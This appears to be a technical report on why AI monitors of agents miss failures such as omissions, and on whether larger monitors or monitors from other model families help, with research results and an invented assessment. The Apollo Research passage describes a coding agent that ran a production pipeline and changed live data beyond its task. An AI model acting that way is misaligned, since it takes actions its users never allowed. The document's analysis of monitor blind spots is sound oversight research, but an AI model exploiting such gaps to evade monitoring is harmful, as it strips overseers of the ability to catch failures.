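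Larger models can seem to have learned to notice omissions when they have only become more willing to object. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Those with 7 to 14 billion parameters detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones, while a frontier model did so only about 1.5 times as often. But on lists of related words, the frontier model noticed 57% of the omissions and also proposed additions to 84% of the lists that were already complete. On a second set of lists, generated by an algorithm, the figures were 64% and 54%, but the sample was too small to establish a difference between them.

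### Changing the prompt and the room to reason

The easiest test is to change the instructions. If the monitor has a procedure limit, the right instruction should reduce its misses, as Xu's checking rule did. Fox and colleagues first tried instructions that only widened the judge's task. When they told a yes-or-no judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy, it flagged 40% of notes with omissions instead of 10%, but also 32% of correct notes instead of 9%. Asking eight times and rewording the prompt with an automatic optimiser didn't produce a usable detector either.

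The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues implemented this procedure as a series of separate model calls, which caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms.

That prompt came from an early run of the optimiser and had looked useless because the judge had no room to reason. On a held-out set of notes, the judge using this prompt ranked the flawed copy lower 55% of the time without reasoning and 67% with it. An evaluator who tested only new prompts, or only more reasoning, could have missed this, so the two need to be tested together.

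Most omissions still got through, so the missing procedure explains only part of the blind spot. Both methods failed when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the summary mentioned. Switching to a Gemini judge didn't remove the general weakness either, although one version caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Gemini's provider doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off, so that improvement could come from the reasoning or the model.

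A fixed prompt can also make larger models look worse than they are. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then asked three small and four large models to solve these problems briefly:

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
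|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

When answers were kept brief, the large models overtook the small ones on mathematics and science questions, but brevity made no useful difference on a reading benchmark. The weights didn't change, so a lack of parameters wasn't what held the large models back on the first two benchmarks. Hakim suggests that they made mistakes by elaborating too much.

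The size of the effect is doubtful, though. Hakim picked problems on which small models had done better, and some will have qualified by luck, so almost any new prompt would narrow the gap. The two reversals also rest on only 13 mathematics and 11 science problems. Hakim calls the reduction an upper-bound estimate because the large models in this experiment had a strong tendency to over-elaborate. Testing brevity on all 1,485 problems would give a fairer estimate.

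Even when a prompt works, the monitor may still have a limit in its training or design. For example, listing facts one by one can get around such a limit by turning a hard check into many easy ones. If the prompts fail, the evaluator may not have found the right one.

### Marking the gaps

Researchers have also blamed attention itself for models' failure to notice omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, number sequences and code changes, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The score, F1, is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few others. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71%. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

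Fu and colleagues suggest that attention can't easily focus on a gap, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something:

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

GPT-4.1, the larger version of GPT-4.1-mini, scored 49.3 without markers. Marking the gaps therefore helped the small model slightly more than switching to the large one would have, but in real use, marking the gaps requires already knowing where they are.

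This experiment supports the attention hypothesis less than it seems to. A marker gives attention something to focus on, but it also shows the model where to look, which would help a model with poor training or no good procedure. All the explanations predict an improvement, so finding one doesn't show which is correct.

The theory of fixed-depth transformers doesn't rule out the task either. A model can search the copy for each line of the original, and if a search finds nothing, that line was omitted. The searches don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

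The order of the text might matter more. A typical language model can use only earlier text as it processes each line, and AbsenceBench puts the original before the copy, so the model can't search the copy while processing the original. Putting the copy first would test whether this is the obstacle, without changing the model's weights or the evidence. Fu and colleagues did a similar test in which they moved the instructions from before both documents to after them, and Claude's score on a set of poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1.

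Reasoning raised the average scores of Claude and Gemini by only 3 and 8 points, but many newer models reason better. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same task to test GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. GPT-5.2 scored best in most settings. On legal contracts, reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly didn't help Gemini. These models are no longer the newest either, so AbsenceBench can't show that current monitors still have the weakness.

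### Fine-tuning the small monitor on what it misses

If a monitor's blind spot comes from its training, fine-tuning it on the failures it misses should help without any change in size or design. The evaluator trains the monitor on examples of those failures and on similar cases without failures, then tests it on new cases. To measure how much of the improvement comes from general practice at monitoring, the evaluator trains a second copy on the same number of failures of another kind.

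OwlSight's average lead over much larger monitors shows how much training can improve a monitor without making it larger. If a fine-tuned monitor catches new failures, then neither its size nor its architecture made those failures impossible to catch. But the monitor may have learned a shortcut. In Xu's first set of scenarios, the leaked value was usually the larger or later one, so fine-tuning on them could have taught a monitor to flag large values. New cases from the same generator would share this pattern and make the blind spot seem to be gone. The test cases should therefore come from a different source and include similar cases without failures that have the same superficial features.

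The monitor might also have become worse at the old categories, and retesting it on them would show whether it has. A small model may be able to learn any one category but not all of them together, which would still be a parametric limit.

A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because there may have been too few examples or the settings may have been poor. The evaluator can train on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples and see whether the miss rate is still falling at 2,000. The evaluator can also fine-tune a larger model from the same family on the same examples. If the small monitor stops improving at a high miss rate and the larger one doesn't, the small one probably has too few parameters.

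Even successful fine-tuning can't tell a training limit apart from a procedure limit, because it may only teach the monitor to make a check it was already capable of. So it makes sense to try prompts first.

### Changing the architecture with the data fixed

A direct test of an architectural limit requires two models with different architectures but the same size and training data. Training such pairs is expensive, so few exist at a useful size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to such a pair in *Olmo Hybrid*, with a 7B model based on Olmo 3. They replaced attention in three quarters of the layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent method that updates a fixed-size memory as it processes text.

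Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on a broad knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens. Here is how the two compare on RULER, a benchmark that measures how well models use long inputs:

| Model and position method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

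YaRN adapts rotary position encoding to longer inputs, while DroPE removes it. With the same position method, the hybrid does worse on short inputs and better on long ones. If monitors behave the same way, a new architecture could reduce misses in long logs but increase them in short ones, and an average over both would hide these changes.

The layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced used sliding-window attention, which reaches back only 4,096 tokens in their description of the Olmo 3 configuration. The hybrid's advantage on longer inputs might come from losing that window rather than from gaining a recurrent memory, so the comparison still doesn't identify ordinary attention as the problem.

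The hybrid also has more parameters than Olmo 3 (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion) and fewer heads. In mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, Merrill and colleagues filtered the data slightly and doubled the batch size. The hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code before this stage (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly higher after it (32.9 against 32.1). An evaluator who tested the models only before mid-training might have concluded that the design was bad for code, although further training removed the deficit.

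It can be impossible to change only one part of a design. *DiffuMamba* (2025) compares attention with Mamba in models that generate text by filling in masked words. Mamba layers have more parameters, so the researchers halved the expansion in the feed-forward blocks to keep the total parameter counts similar. Any difference in errors could come from the Mamba layers or from the smaller feed-forward blocks.

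A new architecture can also introduce its own blind spot. Recurrent models have to store everything they have read in a fixed amount of memory, and Fichtl and colleagues list this among the models' main weaknesses. A purely recurrent monitor might follow a long series of swaps but fail to recall an exact account number. If its overall miss rate matched the transformer's, the evaluator would need results by category to see that the architecture mattered.

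### Changing the data with the architecture fixed

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied data, tokenizer and architecture separately, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They compared each model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell along nearly the same curve, whether they were Llama transformers or Mamba models. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The tokenizer had a minor effect, and model size had little or none.

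If two models learn from the same data and predict ordinary text equally well, they should also perform similarly on other tasks on average, even if their designs are very different. When a blind spot persists across a family, it is therefore reasonable to suspect the training data first.

But models with similar average loss can differ greatly in a single skill. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) compares models with about 500 million parameters, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. The losses of Mamba 1 and Mamba 2 differ by less than 1% (3.098 and 3.079). On a test of finding planted information in long text, Mamba 1 scored 19.4 and Mamba 2 scored 35.8. Each model was trained only once, but an architectural blind spot could look like this, with a large gap in one skill and almost no gap in loss. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore don't rule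 out such blind spots.

To test whether training data causes a monitor's blind spot for omissions, the evaluator would train two copies of the model from scratch and change only part of the corpus. One copy might be trained on many pairs of complete and incomplete documents, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If the first copy misses fewer omissions, training on such pairs can reduce the blind spot. This result wouldn't prove that a lack of such pairs caused the blind spot, because the extra examples might compensate for a weakness in the model's design.

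Every comparison of this kind needs several training runs with different random seeds. If two runs with the same data and architecture differ by 6 points on omissions, a 5-point difference between architectures is weak evidence that architecture matters. The seed should vary in the original training as well as in fine-tuning, because copies fine-tuned from the same model would share any blind spots that came from its original training run.

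### Replacing one component

An evaluator can replace only the component that seems most likely to lose the evidence, rather than the whole architecture. For example, the last two rows of the RULER table compare two position-encoding methods in Olmo Hybrid. Removing rotary encoding raised the model's score at 64,000 tokens from 76.9 to 85.0 and slightly lowered it at 4,000. A monitor that misses failures only in long logs might have a similar problem. The change required further training, so the scores reflect both the new encoding and the model's adjustment to it. An ordinary transformer might not benefit as much, because the hybrid's recurrent layers already keep track of order.

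Tokenizers are harder to replace, because a language model learns its tokens from the start. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) trained models with different tokenizers on the same text, at both 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Applying this design to monitors would show whether a tokenizer's effect on one category persists at a larger size. Most of the smaller models needed about 85% fewer GPU hours than the larger ones, so an evaluator could try many tokenizers at the small size and repeat only the interesting results at the large one.

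Tong and colleagues changed the tokens without retraining any model by inserting spaces inside words in the AbsenceBench task. This splits familiar tokens into fragments but keeps every letter. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst with a moderate number of random spaces and partly recovered when a space separated every letter. Three worked examples in the prompt didn't help Gemini, the only model tested with them. Placing the spaces more regularly mostly reduced the problem, and on code changes it even improved scores.

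This makes it unlikely that the models merely misunderstood the task. But randomly broken words are both rare in training data and awkward for the tokenizer. A model with the same tokenizer might handle them if it were trained on many such texts, which would mean that the cause is training rather than the tokenizer.

For a monitor that reads screenshots, the evaluator can replace the image encoder while keeping the same language model and training the connection in the same way. If a blind spot disappears with the new encoder but remains with a larger language model, the old encoder probably lost the detail. An easier test is to give the language model an accurate written description of the screenshot, but the description also draws attention to what matters, much like the markers in AbsenceBench.

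The format in which data is presented can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers described identical graphs to a language model in different ways. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. An evaluator should therefore try several formats before spending money on a new component.

Replacing components one at a time can miss a joint cause. Rezaee also describes work on making a model's output independent of the order of its inputs. The proof required replacing both the position encoding and the causal mask, the rule that lets a model use only earlier text. If either of two components is enough to prevent a check, replacing only one will change nothing, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that neither is a cause.

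### Probing the hidden states

A probe tests whether the monitor's activations contain the answer. In Tan and colleagues' study, a probe detected Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors much better than the model's own verdicts did. A gap like this suggests that the monitor encodes the relevant evidence but doesn't use it in its verdict. The cause is then more likely to be procedure or training than an encoder that lost the detail.

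Probes can also show where information disappears. If a probe detects a small warning icon in the image encoder's output but not in the language model's later layers, a better encoder won't help much. If the encoder's output contains no information about the icon, prompting the language model differently won't recover it.

Rezaee distinguishes preserving information from computing with it, and a probe's results can make one look like the other. For omissions, the monitor's activations might preserve every fact in the transcript and the note without the monitor ever comparing them. A powerful probe could learn to make the comparison itself, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the monitor. A simple linear probe reduces this risk. Retraining the probe with shuffled labels shows how well it can do by memorising its examples, and testing it on cases from another source checks whether it relies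 on shortcuts.

A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information, because they may hold it in a form that the probe can't read. If the probe succeeds, the monitor may still be unable to use the information without retraining.

### What each cause predicts

The table gives the expected effect on the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate if only one cause is at work:

| Test | Information | Procedure | Training | Parametric | Architectural |
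|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply more evidence, such as a second run | Falls | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Add a checking procedure and room to reason | No change | Falls | Little change | Little change | Falls if one pass allowed too few steps |
| Fine-tune the small monitor | No change | Falls | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Use a larger sibling | No change | May fall | Little change if the data are the same | Falls | Little change, unless extra layers help |
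| Change the architecture only | No change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Change the training data only | No change | May fall | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Replace one component | No change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls if that component was the obstacle |
| Probe the hidden states | Chance | Above chance | Either | Often near chance | Near chance once the design has lost the detail |

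No single row identifies every cause. For instance, fine-tuning can remove both procedure limits and training limits, and only the prompt test helps tell them apart. A blind spot can also have several causes at once, so each remedy may work only partly.

### An invented assessment of four monitors

Suppose a company's AI agents write summaries of their maintenance work, and a monitor compares each summary with the full log. Some bad summaries contain a false statement, while others leave out a failed safety check. The company tests monitors of four sizes from one model family, each on 400 failures of each type taken from other companies' logs, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%.

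| Monitor | False statements missed | Omissions missed | Omissions missed with a list-and-check prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 40% | 84% | 78% |
| 8B | 22% | 82% | 66% |
| 32B | 12% | 81% | 55% |
| 128B | 7% | 80% | 49% |

With the original prompt, the miss rate for omissions declines only slightly, and the decline could be due to chance because each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Experts who read the same logs and summaries miss only 8% of the omissions at the same false-alarm rate, so missing evidence and faulty labels can't account for much of the problem.

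The new prompt improves the 128B monitor by 31 points and the 2B by only 6. Part of the blind spot is therefore a procedure limit. Size matters once the monitors follow a better procedure, even though the curve was flat under the old prompt.

Next, the company fine-tunes the 8B monitor on 3,000 omissions from its own logs, together with matching sound summaries:

| Monitor and test | Omissions missed |
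|---|---|
| 8B, original | 82% |
| 8B, fine-tuned on 3,000 false statements instead | 80% |
| 8B, fine-tuned on omissions | 45% |
| The same monitor, tested on new logs from the company itself | 21% |
| 8B, fine-tuned on omissions, with the list-and-check prompt and reasoning | 34% |
| 32B, fine-tuned on omissions | 31% |

The 21% result is too optimistic. The monitor does much worse on other companies' logs, probably because it learned some wording specific to the logs it was trained on. The fall from 82% to 45% is still large, and training on false statements barely helped. The miss rate was 62% after training on 750 omissions and 53% after 1,500, so it was still falling when the examples ran out.

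If the experts' 8% is the best possible result, the 8B monitor could improve by up to 74 points. The prompt alone improves it by 16 points, fine-tuning alone by 37, and both together by 48. The separate gains add up to 53, so their benefits overlap by about 5 points.

A probe on the original 8B monitor's activations scores 0.82 on other companies' logs, compared with 0.70 for the monitor's own verdicts and 0.50 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The activations evidently contain information that the verdicts don't reflect.

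The company can't afford to retrain the 8B monitor from the start, so it trains 1B models to compare designs and data. Each version has three runs, and all of them receive the same fine-tuning on omissions:

| 1B model | Omissions missed in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, usual data | 58%, 61%, 64% | 61% |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrence, usual data | 57%, 60%, 63% | 60% |
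| Transformer with a different tokenizer, usual data | 59%, 62%, 62% | 61% |
| Transformer, data with added document comparisons | 46%, 49%, 52% | 49% |

The hybrid's 1-point advantage is much smaller than the spread between runs. The new tokenizer makes no difference on average. The new data lowers the miss rate by 12 points, and every run with it has a lower miss rate than any run without it.

The blind spot most likely comes from a training limit and, to a lesser extent, a procedure limit. The company should collect more varied examples of omissions, fine-tune the 32B monitor on them and use the new prompt. Before any fine-tuning, moving from 8B to 32B lowered the miss rate by just 1 point. After fine-tuning, the same move lowers it by 14 points, so the larger model may now be worth its cost.

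That 14-point gain leaves some doubt about the role of size. The 8B monitor may have too few parameters to learn the task fully, or the 32B may learn more from each example. Training both on many more omissions would help distinguish these explanations, because the gap should persist if the 8B has too few parameters and shrink if the 32B just learns more per example.

The tests also can't fully rule out the architecture as a cause. The hybrid still uses attention in some layers, so both designs might share a limit, and a difference that doesn't show at 1B could appear in larger models or longer logs. The best monitor so far misses 31% of omissions where experts miss 8%, and none of these experiments explains that 23-point gap.

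## A larger monitor compared with a second monitor from another family

Instead of moving to a larger monitor, the company with the omission problem could keep its current one and add a second from another developer. Which option works better depends mainly on how many failures the second monitor catches that the first one misses.

### The joint miss rate of two monitors

Suppose two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂. Give each monitor a 1 for every failure it misses and a 0 for every failure it catches. The product of the two numbers is 1 only if both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. If the misses were independent, that average would be m₁m₂. The difference between the two is the covariance, and dividing it by both standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)), gives the correlation r. Rearranging:

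joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of failures and their misses have correlation r, they both miss a fraction 0.01 + 0.09r of failures. That is 3.7% when r is 0.3 and 8.2% when r is 0.8. If one larger monitor that misses 5% costs the same as the pair, the pair misses fewer failures as long as r is below about 0.44.

However, an operator who raises an alarm when either monitor flags a case also gets the false alarms of both. The next table assumes that each monitor flags 5% of sound cases and that their false alarms are as correlated as their misses:

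| Arrangement | Failures missed | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One original monitor | 10% | 5% |
| Two monitors, r = 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Two monitors, r = 0.8 | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| One larger monitor | 5% | 5% |

Across 100 failures and 10,000 sound cases, the pair with r = 0.3 catches about one more failure than the larger monitor but raises about 330 more false alarms.

For a fair comparison, the pair should also flag 5% of sound cases, so each monitor can flag only about 3%. If the scores for sound cases and failures follow normal curves of equal spread, this stricter threshold raises each monitor's miss rate to about 15% and the joint miss rate to about 6%, which makes the larger monitor slightly better. The pair would need an r of about 0.2 to match it. Averaging the two scores and applying one threshold does a little better, matching the larger monitor at an r of about 0.3.

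### How independent other families are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If monitors' misses were as correlated as these errors, two monitors that each miss 10% would both miss the same 7.7% to 8.4%. But the errors are in stated probabilities, so their correlations can't really stand in for r. The models are also old.

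Several newer studies measure correlations between right-or-wrong errors, which are closer to r:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on a mix of standard benchmarks and on a harder set of academic questions.
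- Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared Qwen models of three sizes with models from four different families on mathematics and science questions.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies in RewardBench, a test for judges.

The table shows what each correlation would imply for two monitors that each miss 10%:

| Study | r within a family | r between families | Joint miss rate within a family | Joint miss rate between families |
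|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.436 | 0.389 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Chen, standard mix | 0.528 | 0.459 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder set | 0.402 | 0.380 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 | 4.6% | 4.8% |

Choosing a second monitor from another family rather than the same family changes the joint miss rate by less than a percentage point in every row. Even this small difference may overstate the benefit. Kohli's study had only two same-family pairs, and its three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. In Liu, the difference between within-family and between-family correlation comes from one 30-problem mathematics contest. Without that contest, the average correlation is about 0.49 in both cases.

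None of these studies measured misses alone, and most of the tasks didn't involve monitoring. But if the correlations carry over to misses in monitoring, adding a second monitor of similar quality wouldn't quite match using one larger monitor that halves the miss rate at the same false-alarm rate.

Using the strongest available models doesn't prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on a safety dataset. This fits earlier evidence that accurate models tend to make similar errors. On RewardBench, a pair of these models was wrong together about 7.7 times as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

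A strong monitor paired with a weak one may miss fewer problems than two strong monitors, but it may also raise many more false alarms. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. On RewardBench, the three leading models were wrong 8% of the time on average and the small ones 34%. Two monitors with those miss rates and a correlation of 0.07 would both miss 3.6% of problems, compared with 4.8% for two strong monitors with a correlation of 0.56. But if the monitors also made errors at these rates on sound cases, the mixed pair would wrongly flag 38% of them and the strong pair 11%.

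*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) is the most direct test of whether family matters. It compared 24 monitors from nine families and found that detection was not measurably better with a partner from another family than with an equally skilled partner from the same family.

### Consensus against a single verifier

Liu's study appears to support using several families over one good verifier. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem. Qwen3-235B and three models from other families then each solved the problem without seeing the candidates, and a program chose the candidate that matched the answers of the most models. On all seven benchmarks, this method chose the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B did when it scored its own candidates, though on one small benchmark the difference could have been due to chance.

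The single verifier in this comparison was no larger than the solver, and it was checking its own work, which is where verifiers tend to help least ("Larger verifiers judging answers from their own family"). Liu also tested two verifiers trained to score mathematical reasoning, both from the Qwen2.5 line, which makes it possible to compare a larger verifier with consensus:

| Method of choosing an answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
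|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B scores its own candidates | 93.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Trained verifier, 7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Trained verifier, 72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| Consensus of four families | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |

The 72B verifier beat the 7B on three of the four tests, and consensus beat both on all four. However, each AIME contest has only 30 problems, and consensus's lead over the 72B on GPQA is within the margin of error. The panel also used newer and probably more capable models, so family isn't the only difference.

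Consensus of this kind needs a problem with a short final answer that each model can work out independently. A monitor reading a log of an agent's actions has to judge the log itself rather than solve such a problem, so combining several judgements may not help as much. On one dataset in Kohli's study, the best single judge reached 84.2%, while a majority vote of all nine reached 77.7%.

### Calibration and cost in grading coding agents

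Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tests models on a task closer to a deployed monitor's work. The researchers inserted failures into real coding sessions and had 16 models grade the severity of each from 1 to 10. They compared these grades with reference grades from a more elaborate process that used several models and information about the inserted failures.

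Monitors from different families differed in which actions they rated as serious. In one session, the user asked for a bug fix and some tests, but the agent ran the full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference grade was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the session a 2, the stronger Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. In another session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference grade was 2, while Opus 4.8 gave the session a 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

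Setting a separate threshold for each model can correct a general tendency to grade too low or too high, but not a tendency to excuse one kind of failure. A second monitor from another family might help with that. After subtracting the reference grades, Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of Claude models and 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern.

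The improvement from combining families was modest. The best single model's grades were off by 0.90 points on average. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, was off by 0.85, and the best group of three by 0.82. Apollo Research used the same data to choose these combinations and to measure them, so the real gains are probably smaller. An average of several models may also match the reference grades partly because those grades came from several models too.

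Adding families can still be cheaper than moving to a larger model. Here is what Apollo Research reports for each grade:

| Monitor or combination | Cost per grade |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.89 |

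An operator using Sonnet 5 would pay $0.15 more per grade to add the other two families, or $0.23 more to switch to Opus 4.8. These prices depend on the length of the models' written justifications and on reasoning settings, so another operator's costs could be quite different. Apollo Research also found that averaging two cheap models often beat a single expensive one.

### When each choice wins

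The invented example from the start of the report shows how the choice depends on where the misses are. The small monitor missed 40% of types A and B and 90% of type C. Its operator could replace it with a larger monitor from the same family, or add a second small monitor from another family. Suppose the second monitor also misses 40% of types A and B, and that its misses within each type are independent of the first monitor's. It might miss only 20% of type C, or it might miss 90%, as the first does.

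| Choice | A missed, of 600 | B missed, of 300 | C missed, of 100 | Total | Total if the mix shifts to 300 A, 200 B and 500 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger sibling | 30 | 30 | 90 | 150 | 485 |
| Add a family that handles C | 96 | 48 | 18 | 162 | 170 |
| Add a family that shares the gap | 96 | 48 | 81 | 225 | 485 |

With the original mix, the larger sibling has the fewest misses overall. It is the better choice when the misses are mostly hard cases spread across categories, because greater capability can reduce misses in every category. Many of the same cases would also be hard for a second monitor of the same quality. The table also makes both pairs look better than they are, because they raise more false alarms than the larger sibling.

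Adding a monitor from another family is the better choice if type C matters most and that family can detect it. The pair misses 18% of type C, while the larger monitor from the original family misses 90%. The operator should then let either monitor raise an alarm, because averaging their scores could let a low score from the first monitor cancel out a high score from the second. If the new monitor also does well on everything else, replacing the old one would avoid the extra false alarms from running both.

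A single value of r doesn't distinguish these cases. For the pair that shares the gap, r over all 1,000 failures is only 0.09, yet both monitors miss 81% of type C. Hossain and colleagues created a similar situation by reversing reference labels on cases where judges prone to a particular bias had already backed the other answer. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. An operator should therefore calculate the joint miss rate separately for each category.

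Neither a larger monitor nor a second one from another family helps when the monitors' input lacks the evidence, or when every available family has the same gap. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17 (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0–8.1%). No method that picks one of the models' answers could have solved those. Liu found similar cases in science. On one question, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. The cause could be a shared habit or an unclear question, but adding models with the same habit wouldn't have changed the result.

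With three or more monitors, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often they all miss together. If three monitors each miss 10% and every pair jointly misses 3.7%, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0 to 3.7%. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the actual share.

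The operator can test both options on a labelled sample of failures that the current monitor misses, after setting thresholds so that each full setup flags the same share of sound cases. If the larger monitor catches 10 of 60 missed omissions and the monitor from the other family catches 40, the second monitor is worth adding for omissions even if it misses more failures overall. The sample should also include failures that the current monitor catches, because stricter thresholds or a replacement monitor could let some of them through.
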